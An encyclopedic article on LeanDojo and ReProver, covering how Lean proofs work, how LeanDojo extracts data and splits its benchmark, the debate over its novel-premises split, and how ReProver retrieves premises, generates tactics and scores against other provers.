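# LeanDojo and ReProver: retrieval-augmented theorem proving in Lean

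## Proof in Lean and the closed provers of 2023

LeanDojo is an open-source toolkit and benchmark for training language models to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every proof. ReProver ("Retrieval-Augmented Prover") is a small theorem prover released with it. Before proposing a proof step, ReProver looks up potentially useful lemmas in Lean's mathematics library. Kaiyu Yang, then a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, made both with eight co-authors from Caltech, NVIDIA, MIT, UC Santa Barbara and UT Austin. They released the work in June 2023 and presented it later that year in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

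By 2023, language models had been proving theorems in Lean for about two years. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope et al., 2023) criticized these models because they had to memorize the names of the lemmas they used, and because researchers outside the teams that trained them could not realistically reproduce them.

### A proof in five tactics

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. People use it to write ordinary programs as well as definitions, theorems and proofs. The statement of a theorem is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small piece of trusted code, the kernel, checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type.

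Lean's users have also built mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics that runs from basic arithmetic to postgraduate algebra and analysis. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, counted more than 46,000 lemmas in it. By late 2024 it held 161,483 theorems and 82,847 definitions, according to Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*. Lean 3 and Lean 4 are incompatible, and each has its own mathlib. The main LeanDojo experiments use Lean 3, which Lean 4 was replacing in 2023.

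People rarely write proof expressions by hand. They start from the theorem and work backwards with tactics, which are short commands such as "split this into cases" or "rewrite the goal with that equation". At each step, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available for each. A tactic changes the state, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. The tactics build a proof expression, which the kernel checks.

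Yang and his co-authors illustrate this with a theorem nobody would doubt, that the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number: gcd *n* *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean first needs a definition of gcd. The file supplies Euclid's algorithm in two cases, which Lean's documentation still gives in the same form:

- gcd 0 *y* = *y*
- gcd (*x* + 1) *y* = gcd (*y* % (*x* + 1)) (*x* + 1)

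The sign % stands for the remainder after division. The proof then takes five tactics.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `cases n` | Splits the claim into *n* = 0 and *n* a successor | gcd 0 0 = 0, and gcd (*n* + 1) (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1 |
| `unfold gcd` | Applies the definition to the zero case, which closes it | gcd (*n* + 1) (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1 |
| `unfold gcd` | Applies the definition to the other case | gcd ((*n* + 1) % (*n* + 1)) (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1 |
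| `rewrite mod_self` | Replaces the remainder with 0 | gcd 0 (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1 |
| `apply gcd_zero_left` | Matches the goal with the lemma gcd 0 *x* = *x* | None |

(After the split, *n* is the predecessor of the original number, hence the *n* + 1.)

After the third tactic, the definition of gcd no longer helps, because it splits into cases on whether the first argument is zero or a successor, and the first argument is now (*n* + 1) % (*n* + 1). This expression equals zero because a number leaves no remainder when divided by itself, but the proof requires a lemma to establish that. The lemma, `mod_self`, is in another library file that the gcd file imports. The lemma used in the last step, `gcd_zero_left`, is a few lines above the theorem in the same file.

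The lemmas and definitions that a tactic uses in this way are called premises. A proof may use only accessible premises, which are those defined earlier in the same file or in files it imports, directly or indirectly. This rule prevents circular proofs. For example, the proof of the theorem about gcd *n* *n* can use `gcd_zero_left`, so the proof of `gcd_zero_left` cannot use that theorem.

### What the kernel vouches for

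Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the tactics. If a model misspells a lemma or applies one that does not fit, Lean returns an error, and the kernel checks every finished proof. This is a large part of why Yang, who has since moved to Meta's AI research lab, works on formal systems. In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors treat theorem proving as a kind of code generation with an exact test of success, which is attractive for models that otherwise tend to produce plausible falsehoods.

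Yang, Poesia and colleagues argue at length that a proof assistant such as Lean eases two problems in training models on mathematics. The usual method, which uses problems and solutions in ordinary prose, needs a lot of good data, and advanced mathematics has little. It also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is easy when the answer is a number, as in most school competitions, but hard when it is a proof, because experts can take months to check one and experiments in which models check their own reasoning have had mixed results. A proof assistant rejects wrong proofs without a human reader, and a model can learn from each acceptance or rejection, so a prover can produce some of its own training data. The group presented a version of the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position* (2025) and published another in *Communications of the ACM* as *Formal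 Reasoning Meets LLMs* (2026).

The argument about checking has held up better than the one about data. At the end of 2024 the same authors wrote that models trained on prose had mostly not got past high-school competition problems. But in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half with Lean code, so research-level results evidently do not require a formal proof first. However, a sign error has since forced the retraction of three of those papers, none of which had Lean code.

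However, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. Human readers have to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains the problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes the statement false does little harm, since the kernel will not accept a proof of it. A true statement that differs from the intended theorem is worse, because the kernel can accept its proof.

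Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some formalizations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from inside the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in its own right. Reading a Lean statement carefully can also take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

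The kernel can also have bugs, though rarely. A Lean release note from July 2026 reports a fix for a bug that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

Formal statements match their intended meaning more closely in LeanDojo than in OpenAI's papers, because LeanDojo's benchmark takes its theorems from mathlib, where human experts review the definitions and statements. Test sets formalized specially for evaluation are more prone to mismatches, and ReProver's proofs later revealed faulty statements in one of them, ProofNet.

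### Choosing among 130,000 premises

For a machine, the hard line in the gcd proof is `rewrite mod_self`. The prover has to find the premise that turns (*n* + 1) % (*n* + 1) into 0 and write its name exactly. The snapshot of mathlib in the LeanDojo benchmark contains 130,262 premises. The rule about imports excludes many of them for any given theorem but leaves tens of thousands.

Tactics are open-ended in other ways too. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, contrast theorem proving with Go, where a player chooses from a finite set of legal moves. A tactic may contain a mathematical term that appears nowhere in the goal. To prove that some real number *x* satisfies *x* + 3 = 0, for example, the prover has to come up with −3. A language model can compose such a term from its input, but a lemma name it invents is useless unless the library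 contains that name.

The language-model provers before ReProver took the proof state as input and generated a tactic. No model of the time could also take the whole library as input, so a prover had to learn the link between "a number modulo itself" and `mod_self` in training. This works if the training proofs used `mod_self` on similar goals, but it fails for a lemma that no training proof used, because nothing in the input or in what the model has learned connects the goal with the lemma's name. Polu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding the name of the theorem being proved to the input. The name gives a hint about where the theorem is in the library, and so about which lemmas are likely to be available. They describe the name as a weak proxy for everything the model is not shown.

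Mathlib changes every week, and in the five weeks after Han and colleagues extracted their data, it gained 2,807 theorems, many of them about new definitions. Their best model proved 48.4% of the theorems in its ordinary test set but only 37.1% of the new ones. The drop is worse than it looks, because more of the new theorems were trivial. The built-in tactic `refl`, which only checks whether two sides agree by definition, proved 1.1% of the test set and 11.6% of the new theorems on its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unseen lemma names, because the goals also contained unfamiliar concepts, but it still shows that the model did worse as soon as the library changed.

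A model that relies on memory still has some chance of naming a new lemma, because names in mathlib tend to describe what the lemma says, as `gcd_zero_left` does, and a model can learn the convention. When Han's team gave their model the statements of new theorems and had it produce names, its first guess matched the human choice 20% of the time, and one of its first sixteen guesses did so 30% of the time. A prover in the middle of a proof has a harder task. It isn't given the statement of the lemma it needs, so it would have to guess that the lemma exists before it could guess the name.

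Yang's team took the more direct route and gave the model a short list of candidate premises along with the proof state.

### Three provers that outsiders could not rebuild

Yang and colleagues name three earlier language-model provers for Lean. In all three, a model writes candidate tactics, and a search algorithm runs them in Lean and selects which of the resulting proof states to work on next.

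Han's prover came first. It uses best-first search, keeping a queue of proof states and repeatedly taking the most promising one, generating tactics for it, and adding the resulting states to the queue. The search runs for up to ten minutes per theorem. The paper's main contribution is its training method. Human-written tactic proofs are scarce, so Han and colleagues derived nine more training tasks from the proof expressions underlying them, such as predicting the next lemma or the type of a missing part. Training on these tasks alongside the tactics raised the share of test theorems proved from 32% to 48%.

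This prover was only partly closed. The team published its code for extracting data and running evaluations, and Lean users could sign up to query the model over the internet. The team did not publish the model's weights or the two datasets on which it was first trained, one of them a mathematical collection called WebMath. In one configuration the prover reached 46.0% with WebMath and 40.4% without it, so a group that followed the published recipe exactly could still have scored several points lower without knowing why.

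Polu's team, mostly at OpenAI, made more use of Lean's feedback. They ran a prover on a collection of statements, kept the proofs that Lean accepted, retrained the model on them and repeated the cycle, a method they call expert iteration. By the ninth version of the model, more than 90% of its training data was machine-generated, and its success rate on held-out mathlib theorems, with one attempt each, had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. This result illustrates Yang's argument for automatic feedback. The full training run took about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, then a top-of-the-range graphics processor, so a lab with only one would have needed about five and a half years.

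*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lacroix and colleagues, 2022) described the third prover, which changed the search method. A tactic like `cases n` leaves several goals that all need proofs, whereas a move in a board game leads to a single position. The team adapted the tree search used in game-playing programs to handle these sets of goals, and trained the model while it searched. Their prover solved 58.6% of the validation problems in miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, compared with 47.3% for Polu and colleagues with 64 attempts per problem. It also relied on a synthetic training set and a tool for running Lean that the team kept private.

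ReProver needed 120 GPU hours, while the first and third of these provers each took more than 1,000. But Yang's team could not compare it with any of the three on equal terms. The older provers had trained on versions of mathlib from before March 2022, the earliest date from which LeanDojo can extract data, and their published datasets do not record which premises each proof used. Adding Han's extra exercises to ReProver's training would have taken about ten times as much computing, more than the team had available. They did build part of LeanDojo's code on lean-gym, the program that Polu's team had written and released for running tactics in Lean from outside.

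## How LeanDojo extracts data, runs proofs and splits its benchmark

Lean-gym let a program run tactics in Lean, but it supplied no proofs to learn from. A tactic generator learns from pairs of proof states and the tactics that people applied to them, and a retriever learns from pairs of proof states and premises. Mathlib's source files contain the tactics but not the states, which Lean computes only when it runs a proof. The files also usually identify premises only by short, ambiguous names.

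### What LeanDojo records

LeanDojo runs Lean over a whole project, a process its developers call tracing, and saves four kinds of information:

- the import graph, which links each file to the files it imports
- a syntax tree for each file, which breaks the code down into its nested parts
- every tactic, with the proof state before and after it
- every premise that a tactic names, with its full name, the place of its definition and the places where proofs use it

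Tracing mathlib takes about an hour on 32 processors, according to LeanDojo's *User Guide*, so the software saves the result for reuse, and the developers offer some traced projects for download.

Lean 3 could already export most of this, but not the full names of premises or where they were defined. In the gcd proof, for example, `mod_self` is short for `nat.mod_self`. The prefix is a namespace, a named group of definitions, and premises in different namespaces can share a short name. Lean identifies the right premise during elaboration, the stage between parsing and kernel checking, when it also fills in other details the user left out, including types and implicit arguments.

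Yang and colleagues wrote a patch for Lean 3 that intercepts the elaborator and records its input and output. The input shows where in the proof a premise's name occurs, and the output gives the full name and the location of the definition. Changing Lean's internals could accidentally break its logic, so the team uses the patched version only to extract data and checks proofs with ordinary Lean when evaluating a prover. Lean 4 needs no patch, because a separate program, `ExtractData.lean`, collects the information. It could not extract premises until August 2023, two months after LeanDojo's release.

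One record comes from a theorem about the angle π/2. The initial goal is to show that −π < π/2 and π/2 ≤ π. The tactic `split` turns this into two goals, and `linarith [pi_pos]` proves the first. `linarith` is a tactic for linear inequalities, and `pi_pos` is an extra fact given to it, that π is positive.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tactic | `linarith [pi_pos]` |
| State before | −π < π/2 |
| State after | no goals |
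| Premise as typed | `pi_pos` |
| Full name | `real.pi_pos` |
| Definition | `src/analysis/special_functions/trigonometric/basic.lean`, line 122, column 7 |

The record includes `pi_pos` because a person typed it, but leaves out any lemma that `linarith` used without the person naming it. Piotrowski, Fernández Mir and Ayers (2023), in *Machine-Learned Premise Selection for Lean*, instead collected every theorem in the finished proof expression. That includes lemmas that tactics such as `simp` find automatically, as well as simple facts that a user would rarely write down.

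Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, needed those lemmas too, because a hammer passes a goal and selected premises to an external prover, which has to finish the proof without further help. They criticize LeanDojo for skipping proofs written directly as expressions, and for storing each premise as raw source text, whose meaning can depend on local notation and open namespaces. Skipping those proofs matters less for ReProver, because it writes tactics like `linarith [pi_pos]` and so needs the names that occur in tactics. But LeanDojo's records omit some of what a proof depends on, which also affects the benchmark.

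### From the import graph to accessible premises

LeanDojo finds a theorem's accessible premises by following the import graph back from the theorem's file. On average, about a quarter of the premises in the Lean 3 benchmark (33,160 of 130,262) are accessible to a theorem, and a retriever can ignore the rest.

The restriction gives the prover a little human help. Mathlib's contributors import the files their proofs need, so the list of imports is a rough selection of relevant mathematics. Someone starting a new file has no such list. In *Releasing LeanDojo*, a discussion on the Lean community's Zulip forum, a user asked how to make all of mathlib available. Yang (2023) suggested creating a file that imports everything, which brings back the larger search problem.

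### Running tactics from outside Lean

LeanDojo's interface for proving theorems has two main calls:

- `initialize(theorem)` returns the initial proof state as text.
- `run_tac(state, tactic)` runs a tactic on a given state and returns the next state, or an error if the tactic does not apply or takes too long.

The second call also reports when a proof is complete. Because the caller specifies the state, a search program can return to an earlier state and try a different tactic, which best-first search requires.

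The example in LeanDojo's *Getting Started* proves that *a* + *b* + *c* = *a* + *c* + *b* for natural numbers. Lean parses the left side as (*a* + *b*) + *c*. The tactic `rw [add_assoc, add_comm b, ←add_assoc]` regroups it as *a* + (*b* + *c*), swaps *b* and *c*, and regroups it again. Both sides are then identical, and `run_tac` reports a finished proof.

Lean-gym offered a similar service, but Yang and colleagues found that it rejected 21.1% of correct human-written tactic proofs. They tested Lean-gym and LeanDojo on all such proofs from versions of Lean 3 and mathlib that both tools supported.

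The main cause was how lean-gym handled namespaces. One of the rejected proofs contains the tactic `unfold read`, where `read` could refer to either `buffer.read` or `monad_reader.read`. The original theorem is inside the namespace `buffer`, so Lean uses `buffer.read`. Lean-gym only opened the namespace, which lets a proof use its short names but doesn't give them priority. Lean then resolved `read` to `monad_reader.read`, which it could not unfold, and returned an error.

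LeanDojo avoids the problem by leaving the theorem where it is. It replaces the human proof with a tactic that reads other tactics from an outside program, runs them and sends back the results. Lean reaches this tactic just as it would have reached the human proof, with the same namespaces open. LeanDojo rejected only 1.4% of the proofs, and lean-gym had rejected all of those too.

Wrong rejections make a prover look weaker than it is and mislead a model that trains on Lean's feedback, as Polu's did. A model can still prove the theorem by finding a different proof or writing `buffer.read` in full, so lean-gym did not necessarily lower earlier provers' scores by 21 percentage points. The experiment used only correct proofs, so it measured how often the tools reject good proofs but not whether they ever accept bad ones.

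The 1.4% figure applies only to Lean 3. According to LeanDojo's *Limitations and Caveats*, the developers did not repeat the analysis for Lean 4, so their work does not show how many correct proofs the Lean 4 version rejected before interaction stopped working with newer releases.

The same page lists several other limitations. LeanDojo does not support proofs written as expressions, or proofs that mix expressions with tactics. In principle this excludes no theorem, because a proof can instead use the tactic `exact` followed by an expression, though the result may not resemble what a person would write. LeanDojo also identifies theorems by the keywords `theorem` and `lemma`, so it misses theorems introduced with `def` and can include items that are not theorems in Lean's logical sense. It cannot process Lean 4's own source code, or projects that call code in other programming languages. Lean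 Copilot, built by LeanDojo's own developers, is one such project.

### The benchmark and its two splits

The team used LeanDojo to turn mathlib into a benchmark, first for Lean 3 and then for Lean 4. The figures are for the October 2023 versions.

| | Lean 3 | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 98,734 | 102,514 |
| Premises | 130,262 | 152,695 |
| Tactics | 217,776 | 213,067 |
| Training theorems | 94,734 | 98,514 |
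| Validation theorems | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Test theorems | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The two versions cover much of the same mathematics because Lean's users had just finished converting the old library to Lean 4. In the Lean 3 version, 129,243 tactics, about three-fifths of the total, name at least one premise, and these name 2.13 on average.

The obvious way to choose test theorems is at random, but mathlib's contributors often write several similar theorems in a row. Yang and colleagues give an example about quaternions, four-part numbers for which *ab* and *ba* can differ. Each quaternion *a* has a conjugate, written here as *a*\*, and the file contains three lemmas about conjugates of products:

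| Lemma | Statement | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| `conj_mul` | (*ab*)\* = *b*\**a*\* | `ext; simp; ring_exp` |
| `conj_conj_mul` | (*a*\**b*)\* = *b*\**a* | `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]` |
| `conj_mul_conj` | (*ab*\*)\* = *ba*\* | `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]` |

The last two proofs are identical. If a random split puts `conj_conj_mul` in the training set and `conj_mul_conj` in the test set, a model can prove the test theorem by repeating the proof it memorized.

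The team therefore added a second split, called `novel_premises`, in which the human proof of every test theorem must name at least one premise that no training proof names. For example, the proof of `conj_conj_mul` names `conj_mul` and `conj_conj`, and the proof of `conj_mul_conj` names no premises beyond these two. If `conj_conj_mul` is in the training set, `conj_mul_conj` has to be there as well.

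Under this rule, a premise can count as novel even if the model has trained on that premise's proof. `conj_mul` is a training theorem because its own proof names no premise, but its name may still never occur in a training tactic. The rule also applies only to the human proof, and a prover may find a different one. `ext; simp; ring_exp` might well prove all three quaternion lemmas, in which case a prover could succeed on a "novel" theorem without using the novel premise.

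*LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) had already tested a model on unseen lemmas in Lean. The model was given a goal and had to write out the next lemma to apply. For validation and testing, the researchers reserved 8,000 lemmas that occurred only once in their data. On LeanDojo's split, a model must instead produce a complete proof.

The protection works only for a model trained on the same split's training set. Both splits divide the same theorems, so the random split's training set will contain about 96% of the novel-premises test theorems. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025), which introduced the prover LeanListener, reports results on the novel-premises test set despite a possible overlap with its training data, so those results are weak evidence of how well the prover handles unseen premises.

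### The dispute over novel premises

*LeanDojo Benchmark* (2023) first appeared on June 14, and Lean users on Zulip began to question the new split two weeks later. Kim Morrison, who acknowledged not having looked at the data yet, suspected that the split favored minor theorems. Morrison's reasoning was that interesting theorems tend to involve premises that come up elsewhere, so a theorem with a premise that no other theorem uses may be on a topic few people care about.

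Yang replied that other theorems can use a novel premise too, if they are also outside the training set. He could not judge how hard the test theorems were as mathematics, but his team's model and the other methods they tried all did worse on them. This doesn't quite answer Morrison, because a theorem can be hard for a prover without being interesting. Only 4,000 theorems are outside the training set, so a premise used by more theorems than that cannot be novel. However, an important theorem can still be in the test set if its proof uses one obscure lemma alongside well-known ones.

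Junyan Xu suggested a looser rule, under which no single training proof may use all of a test proof's premises. In the notation above, *P*(*t*) must not be a subset of *P*(*s*) for any training theorem *s*. A test theorem could then combine familiar lemmas from two training proofs, which is reasonable to ask of a prover, but the quaternion shortcut would still be impossible. Yang agreed that such a split would be easy to make, at least for Lean 3. His team had also considered training on old theorems and testing on new ones, but he doubted that this made sense for Lean 4, where most of the library had been converted from Lean 3.

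Heather Macbeth found that the test set's theorems came from 449 of mathlib's roughly 3,000 files. If all files were the same size, 2,000 randomly chosen theorems would come from about 1,500 of them, so the theorems were clearly clustered, even allowing for differences in file size. The test set included theorems from nearly every file on convex analysis but none from the folder on normed spaces. Macbeth thought one could defend the clustering as a test of how a prover copes with a new theory. Yang accepted that the rule might encourage clustering and suggested adding a split by topic.

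However, this clustering does not hold out whole subjects. Macbeth's list includes 83 theorems from 25 files on convex analysis, and several files contributed only one. She had also wondered whether all proofs that mention the real numbers would have to be on the same side of the split. Yang explained that they would not, because a test proof needs only one novel premise and can share the rest with training proofs. A prover may therefore have seen plenty of related mathematics in training. *DAPS* (2026), a premise-selection system, has a stricter test set of 1,000 queries from source files that its developers excluded entirely from training.

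Yang brought up another side effect, which Jason Rute then explained. A proof that names no premise can't name a novel one, so it is never in the test set. This excludes theorems that a single automatic tactic proves, including proofs by `simp` that use library lemmas without naming them. Rute thought this was a big reason the split is so much harder. Xu's rule would have the same effect, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

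The results for `tidy`, a mathlib tactic that tries to finish a proof with fixed heuristics, support Rute. Yang and colleagues report that it proved 23.8% of the random test set but only 5.3% of the novel-premises set. `tidy` does not learn from data, so it could not have memorized training proofs, and the fall must come from the choice of theorems. ReProver fell from 51.2% to 26.3%, and some of that fall presumably has the same cause. The difference between ReProver's two scores therefore does not measure how much it relies on memory.

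Tests of retrieval alone avoid this problem, since they use only tactics that name a premise. In *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a split for Lean 4 in which no premise from the validation or test proofs appears in the training set. When they retrained ReProver's retriever on their data, its top ten results included 36.7% of the premises actually used on a random split and 19.5% on the strict one. Three general-purpose retrieval models, fine-tuned on the same data, each lost less than three points and outperformed it on the strict split. Under LeanDojo's looser novel-premises rule, ReProver's retriever had dropped only from 34.7% to 32.1% in Lean 4. The datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that LeanDojo's split is a fairly mild test of retrieval, because most of the premises in a test proof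 can still have appeared in training.

The split is still useful for comparing provers trained on its training set, since they all face the same theorems and none can simply repeat a training proof. A higher score means that a prover proved more theorems whose human proofs name at least one premise that no training proof names. It does not show that the prover used that premise or can handle an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

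## ReProver: how it works and what it proved

ReProver consists of two small neural networks and a search program. One network, the retriever, ranks the accessible premises by their similarity to the proof state. The other, the tactic generator, takes the state and the top-ranked premises and writes candidate tactics. The search program then runs these tactics in Lean, using best-first search as in Han's prover.

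Both networks start from ByT5, a general-purpose language model from Google. ByT5 processes text byte by byte, whereas most language models first break it into common word fragments. Yang and colleagues chose it because Lean code is full of symbols such as ℕ, which a fixed list of fragments may handle badly. The small version they used has 299 million parameters, compared with 837 million in Han's model. The retriever uses only the encoder, the part of ByT5 that turns text into vectors, while the generator also uses the decoder, which writes text. Their conference slides give a total of 517 million parameters, presumably because the retriever has its own copy of the encoder.

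### Ranking premises by similarity

The retriever represents each premise by its full name and the Lean code that states it. The encoder produces a vector for every byte of this text, and the retriever averages them into one vector, a step called average pooling. It does the same with the proof state. It then ranks the premises by cosine similarity:

sim(*s*, *p*) = *f*(*s*) · *f*(*p*) / (‖*f*(*s*)‖ ‖*f*(*p*)‖)

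Here *f*(*s*) and *f*(*p*) are the vectors for the state and the premise. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the ranking depends on the premise's text, a lemma can rank first even if no tactic in the training data used it.

In ReProver's documentation, Yang and colleagues run the retriever on the goal gcd *n* *n* = *n* with a list of eight premises. The top four are the definition of gcd, `gcd_zero_left`, a lemma restating the recursive case of the definition, and `mod_self`. The other four are unrelated to the goal; one is about polynomials. The human proof needs `mod_self` three tactics later, although the lemma's statement doesn't mention gcd. This selection is much easier than picking four premises from 33,000.

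The retriever can compute the premise vectors in advance, so a new proof state requires only one pass through the encoder. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a retriever for Isabelle, another proof assistant, that adds a second stage. After a similarity ranking like ReProver's, it runs the network on each of the top 1,024 premises together with the state, which gives a more accurate score but takes much longer. Yang's team left this stage out, which may not have hurt ReProver's results much. On theorems from Isabelle's proof archive, the second stage raised the share that Magnushammer proved in a single step from 54.2% to 56.3%.

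### Training the retriever

The retriever trains on proof states where the human's next tactic named at least one premise. Each state comes with one premise that the tactic used (a positive) and several others (negatives). Training minimizes a squared error:

*L* = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*l*ᵢⱼ − sim(*s*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ))²

The label *l*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the human tactic for state *s*ᵢ used premise *p*ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Each ReProver training batch contains 8 states, each with 1 positive and 3 negative premises, for a total of 32 premises. The loss compares every state with all 32 premises, including those that came with other states, giving 8 × 32 = 256 pairs. If no premise is positive for more than one state, 8 of these pairs are positive and 248 are negative.

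Suppose one of the states is the goal in the gcd proof that contains (*n* + 1) % (*n* + 1), and its positive is `mod_self`. With an invented similarity of 0.7, this pair adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the loss. The batch might also include the quaternion lemma `conj_mul` as a premise for another state. With an invented similarity of 0.2 between that lemma and the gcd goal, the pair adds (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04. Training adjusts the encoder to move the first similarity towards 1 and the second towards 0.

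A label of 0 means only that the human did not use the premise at that step. The premise might have worked in a different proof, but training still lowers its similarity. Mikuła and colleagues reduced this problem by adding machine-generated alternative proofs to their data, which took about 17 years of processor time.

At first, Yang's team chose all the negatives at random. The retriever then often confused the right premise with others from the same file, presumably because random negatives are usually about another subject and easy to rule out. So the team took one of each state's three negatives from the same file as the positive. For `mod_self`, this could be another lemma about natural numbers.

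Yang and colleagues removed these in-file negatives and the restriction to accessible premises, one at a time, to measure the effect of each. They also ran BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share, without training. The table shows the percentage of the premises actually used in Lean 3 that ranked first (R@1) or in the top ten (R@10).

| Retriever | Random R@1 | Random R@10 | Novel-premises R@1 | Novel-premises R@10 |
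|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 13.5 | 38.4 | 9.1 | 27.6 |
| ReProver, searching all premises | 11.7 | 36.2 | 7.1 | 23.1 |
| ReProver, no in-file negatives | 10.8 | 33.1 | 7.9 | 25.7 |
| BM25 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 5.9 | 15.5 |
| BM25, searching all premises | 1.9 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

Both techniques help on both splits, but in-file negatives matter more on the random split and the restriction to accessible premises matters more on the novel-premises split. ReProver's R@10 is almost 11 points lower on the novel-premises split than on the random split. The difference was under 3 points in Lean 4, so the novel-premises split can be harder for a retriever than the Lean 4 figures suggest.

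The R@1 figures look very low, partly because R@1 cannot reach 100%. The tactic `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]` names two premises, and only one of them can come first, so even a perfect ranking scores 50% on it. Tactics that name any premises name an average of 2.13, so the maximum R@1 is about 47% when pooled over all premises and somewhat higher when averaged over tactics. R@10 has almost no such limit, but the retriever's top ten results still leave out most of the premises that people used.

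### Writing tactics

ReProver retrieves 100 premises for each state, joins them to the state and cuts the result to 2,300 tokens. Each token is one byte, so only 10 to 15 premises fit. R@10, the share of needed premises ranked in the top 10, is therefore a fair guide to how often a needed premise reaches the generator, which is less than half the time. When a needed premise is missing, the generator has to produce its name from what it learned in training or find a tactic that works without it.

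The generator learns to reproduce the human tactic from this input. During training, the team dropped each retrieved premise with probability 0.5 before truncating the input. About 50 of the 100 premises remain, and the 10 to 15 that fit come from roughly the top 20 to 30. The paper doesn't explain why, but dropping premises probably keeps the generator from relying too heavily on the retrieved list, which is often incomplete.

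The documentation includes an example of the generator's suggestions for proving gcd *n* *n* = *n*. Given the definition of gcd and `mod_self`, its first suggestion is `cases n`, as in the human proof. A second generator, which Yang and colleagues trained without retrieval, suggests `rw [Nat.gcd_comm]`, which swaps the arguments of gcd and leaves the goal unchanged because both are *n*.

Training ReProver took five days on a single A100 GPU, or 120 GPU hours. Testing took two days on eight V100s, an older type of GPU, so it used more GPU time than training did.

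### Searching for a proof

At each step, the generator proposes 64 tactics and assigns each a probability. The search scores a state by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities (log-likelihoods) for all the tactics leading to it, and always expands the state with the highest score.

Suppose that for gcd *n* *n* = *n* the generator gives `cases n` a probability of 0.5 and `induction n` a probability of 0.3. The search expands the state after `cases n` first and gets two new states. With these invented numbers, the queue looks like this:

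| Tactics so far | Probability | Sum of log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| `induction n` | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| `cases n`, `unfold gcd` | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61 |
| `cases n`, `simp` | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30 |

The search now turns to `induction n`, even though the generator gave `cases n` a higher probability. If the best tactic after `induction n` has a probability of only 0.2, the new state's sum is −2.81, and the search goes back to `cases n` followed by `unfold gcd`. Every tactic lowers the sum, so the search tends to favor short proofs made of likely tactics.

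The generator is less reliable on its own. Its input contains the current state but not the tactics that led there, so it can repeat itself. Lev Stambler, a Zulip user, tried the example theorem about *a* + *b* + *c*, generating only four candidates, and the generator repeatedly suggested `rw [add_comm]`. Yang replied that this was expected from the generator alone, and that searching over many candidates eliminates the loops.

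### Scores on the benchmark

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues compared ReProver with the same kind of generator trained without retrieval, with GPT-4, and with the mathlib tactic `tidy`. Each prover had one attempt at each theorem, with a ten-minute limit. The scores are from 2023, and later provers have far surpassed them.

| Prover | Random split (%) | Novel-premises split (%) |
|---|---|---|
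| ReProver, Lean 3 | 51.2 | 26.3 |
| Without retrieval, Lean 3 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, Lean 3 | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| `tidy`, Lean 3 | 23.8 | 5.3 |
| ReProver, Lean 4 | 48.6 | 19.9 |
| Without retrieval, Lean 4 | 44.5 | 16.2 |

Retrieval adds between 3.1 and 4.1 percentage points in all four comparisons. On the random split in Lean 3, the gain of 3.6 points means that ReProver proved 72 more of the 2,000 test theorems. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but the team reports only one score per setting and does not estimate how much scores vary between training runs.

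Most of ReProver's success therefore comes from the generator and the search. About two-fifths of the tactics in the benchmark name no premise, and the retriever often misses the premises the others need, which helps explain this. Retrieval helped proportionally more with novel premises, where memory is least useful. It raised the number of theorems proved by 13% on the novel-premises split and by 8% on the random split. In Lean 4, the increases were 23% and 9%. The gain in percentage points was not larger on the novel-premises split, but the baseline there is also much lower.

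For a simple GPT-4 baseline in 2023, Yang's team gave the model the theorem's name, its file path and the current proof state, and asked for 35 tactics with confidence scores, which they used in a best-first search. GPT-4 received no examples or retrieved premises. For a theorem about the integral of a power of cosine, its suggestions included `interval_integ_timedout`, apparently an invented name, with a confidence of 0.80. The team concluded that leading language models could not do the task out of the box, but they called their prompting naive, and better prompting might have raised GPT-4's score.

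### Competition problems and textbook exercises

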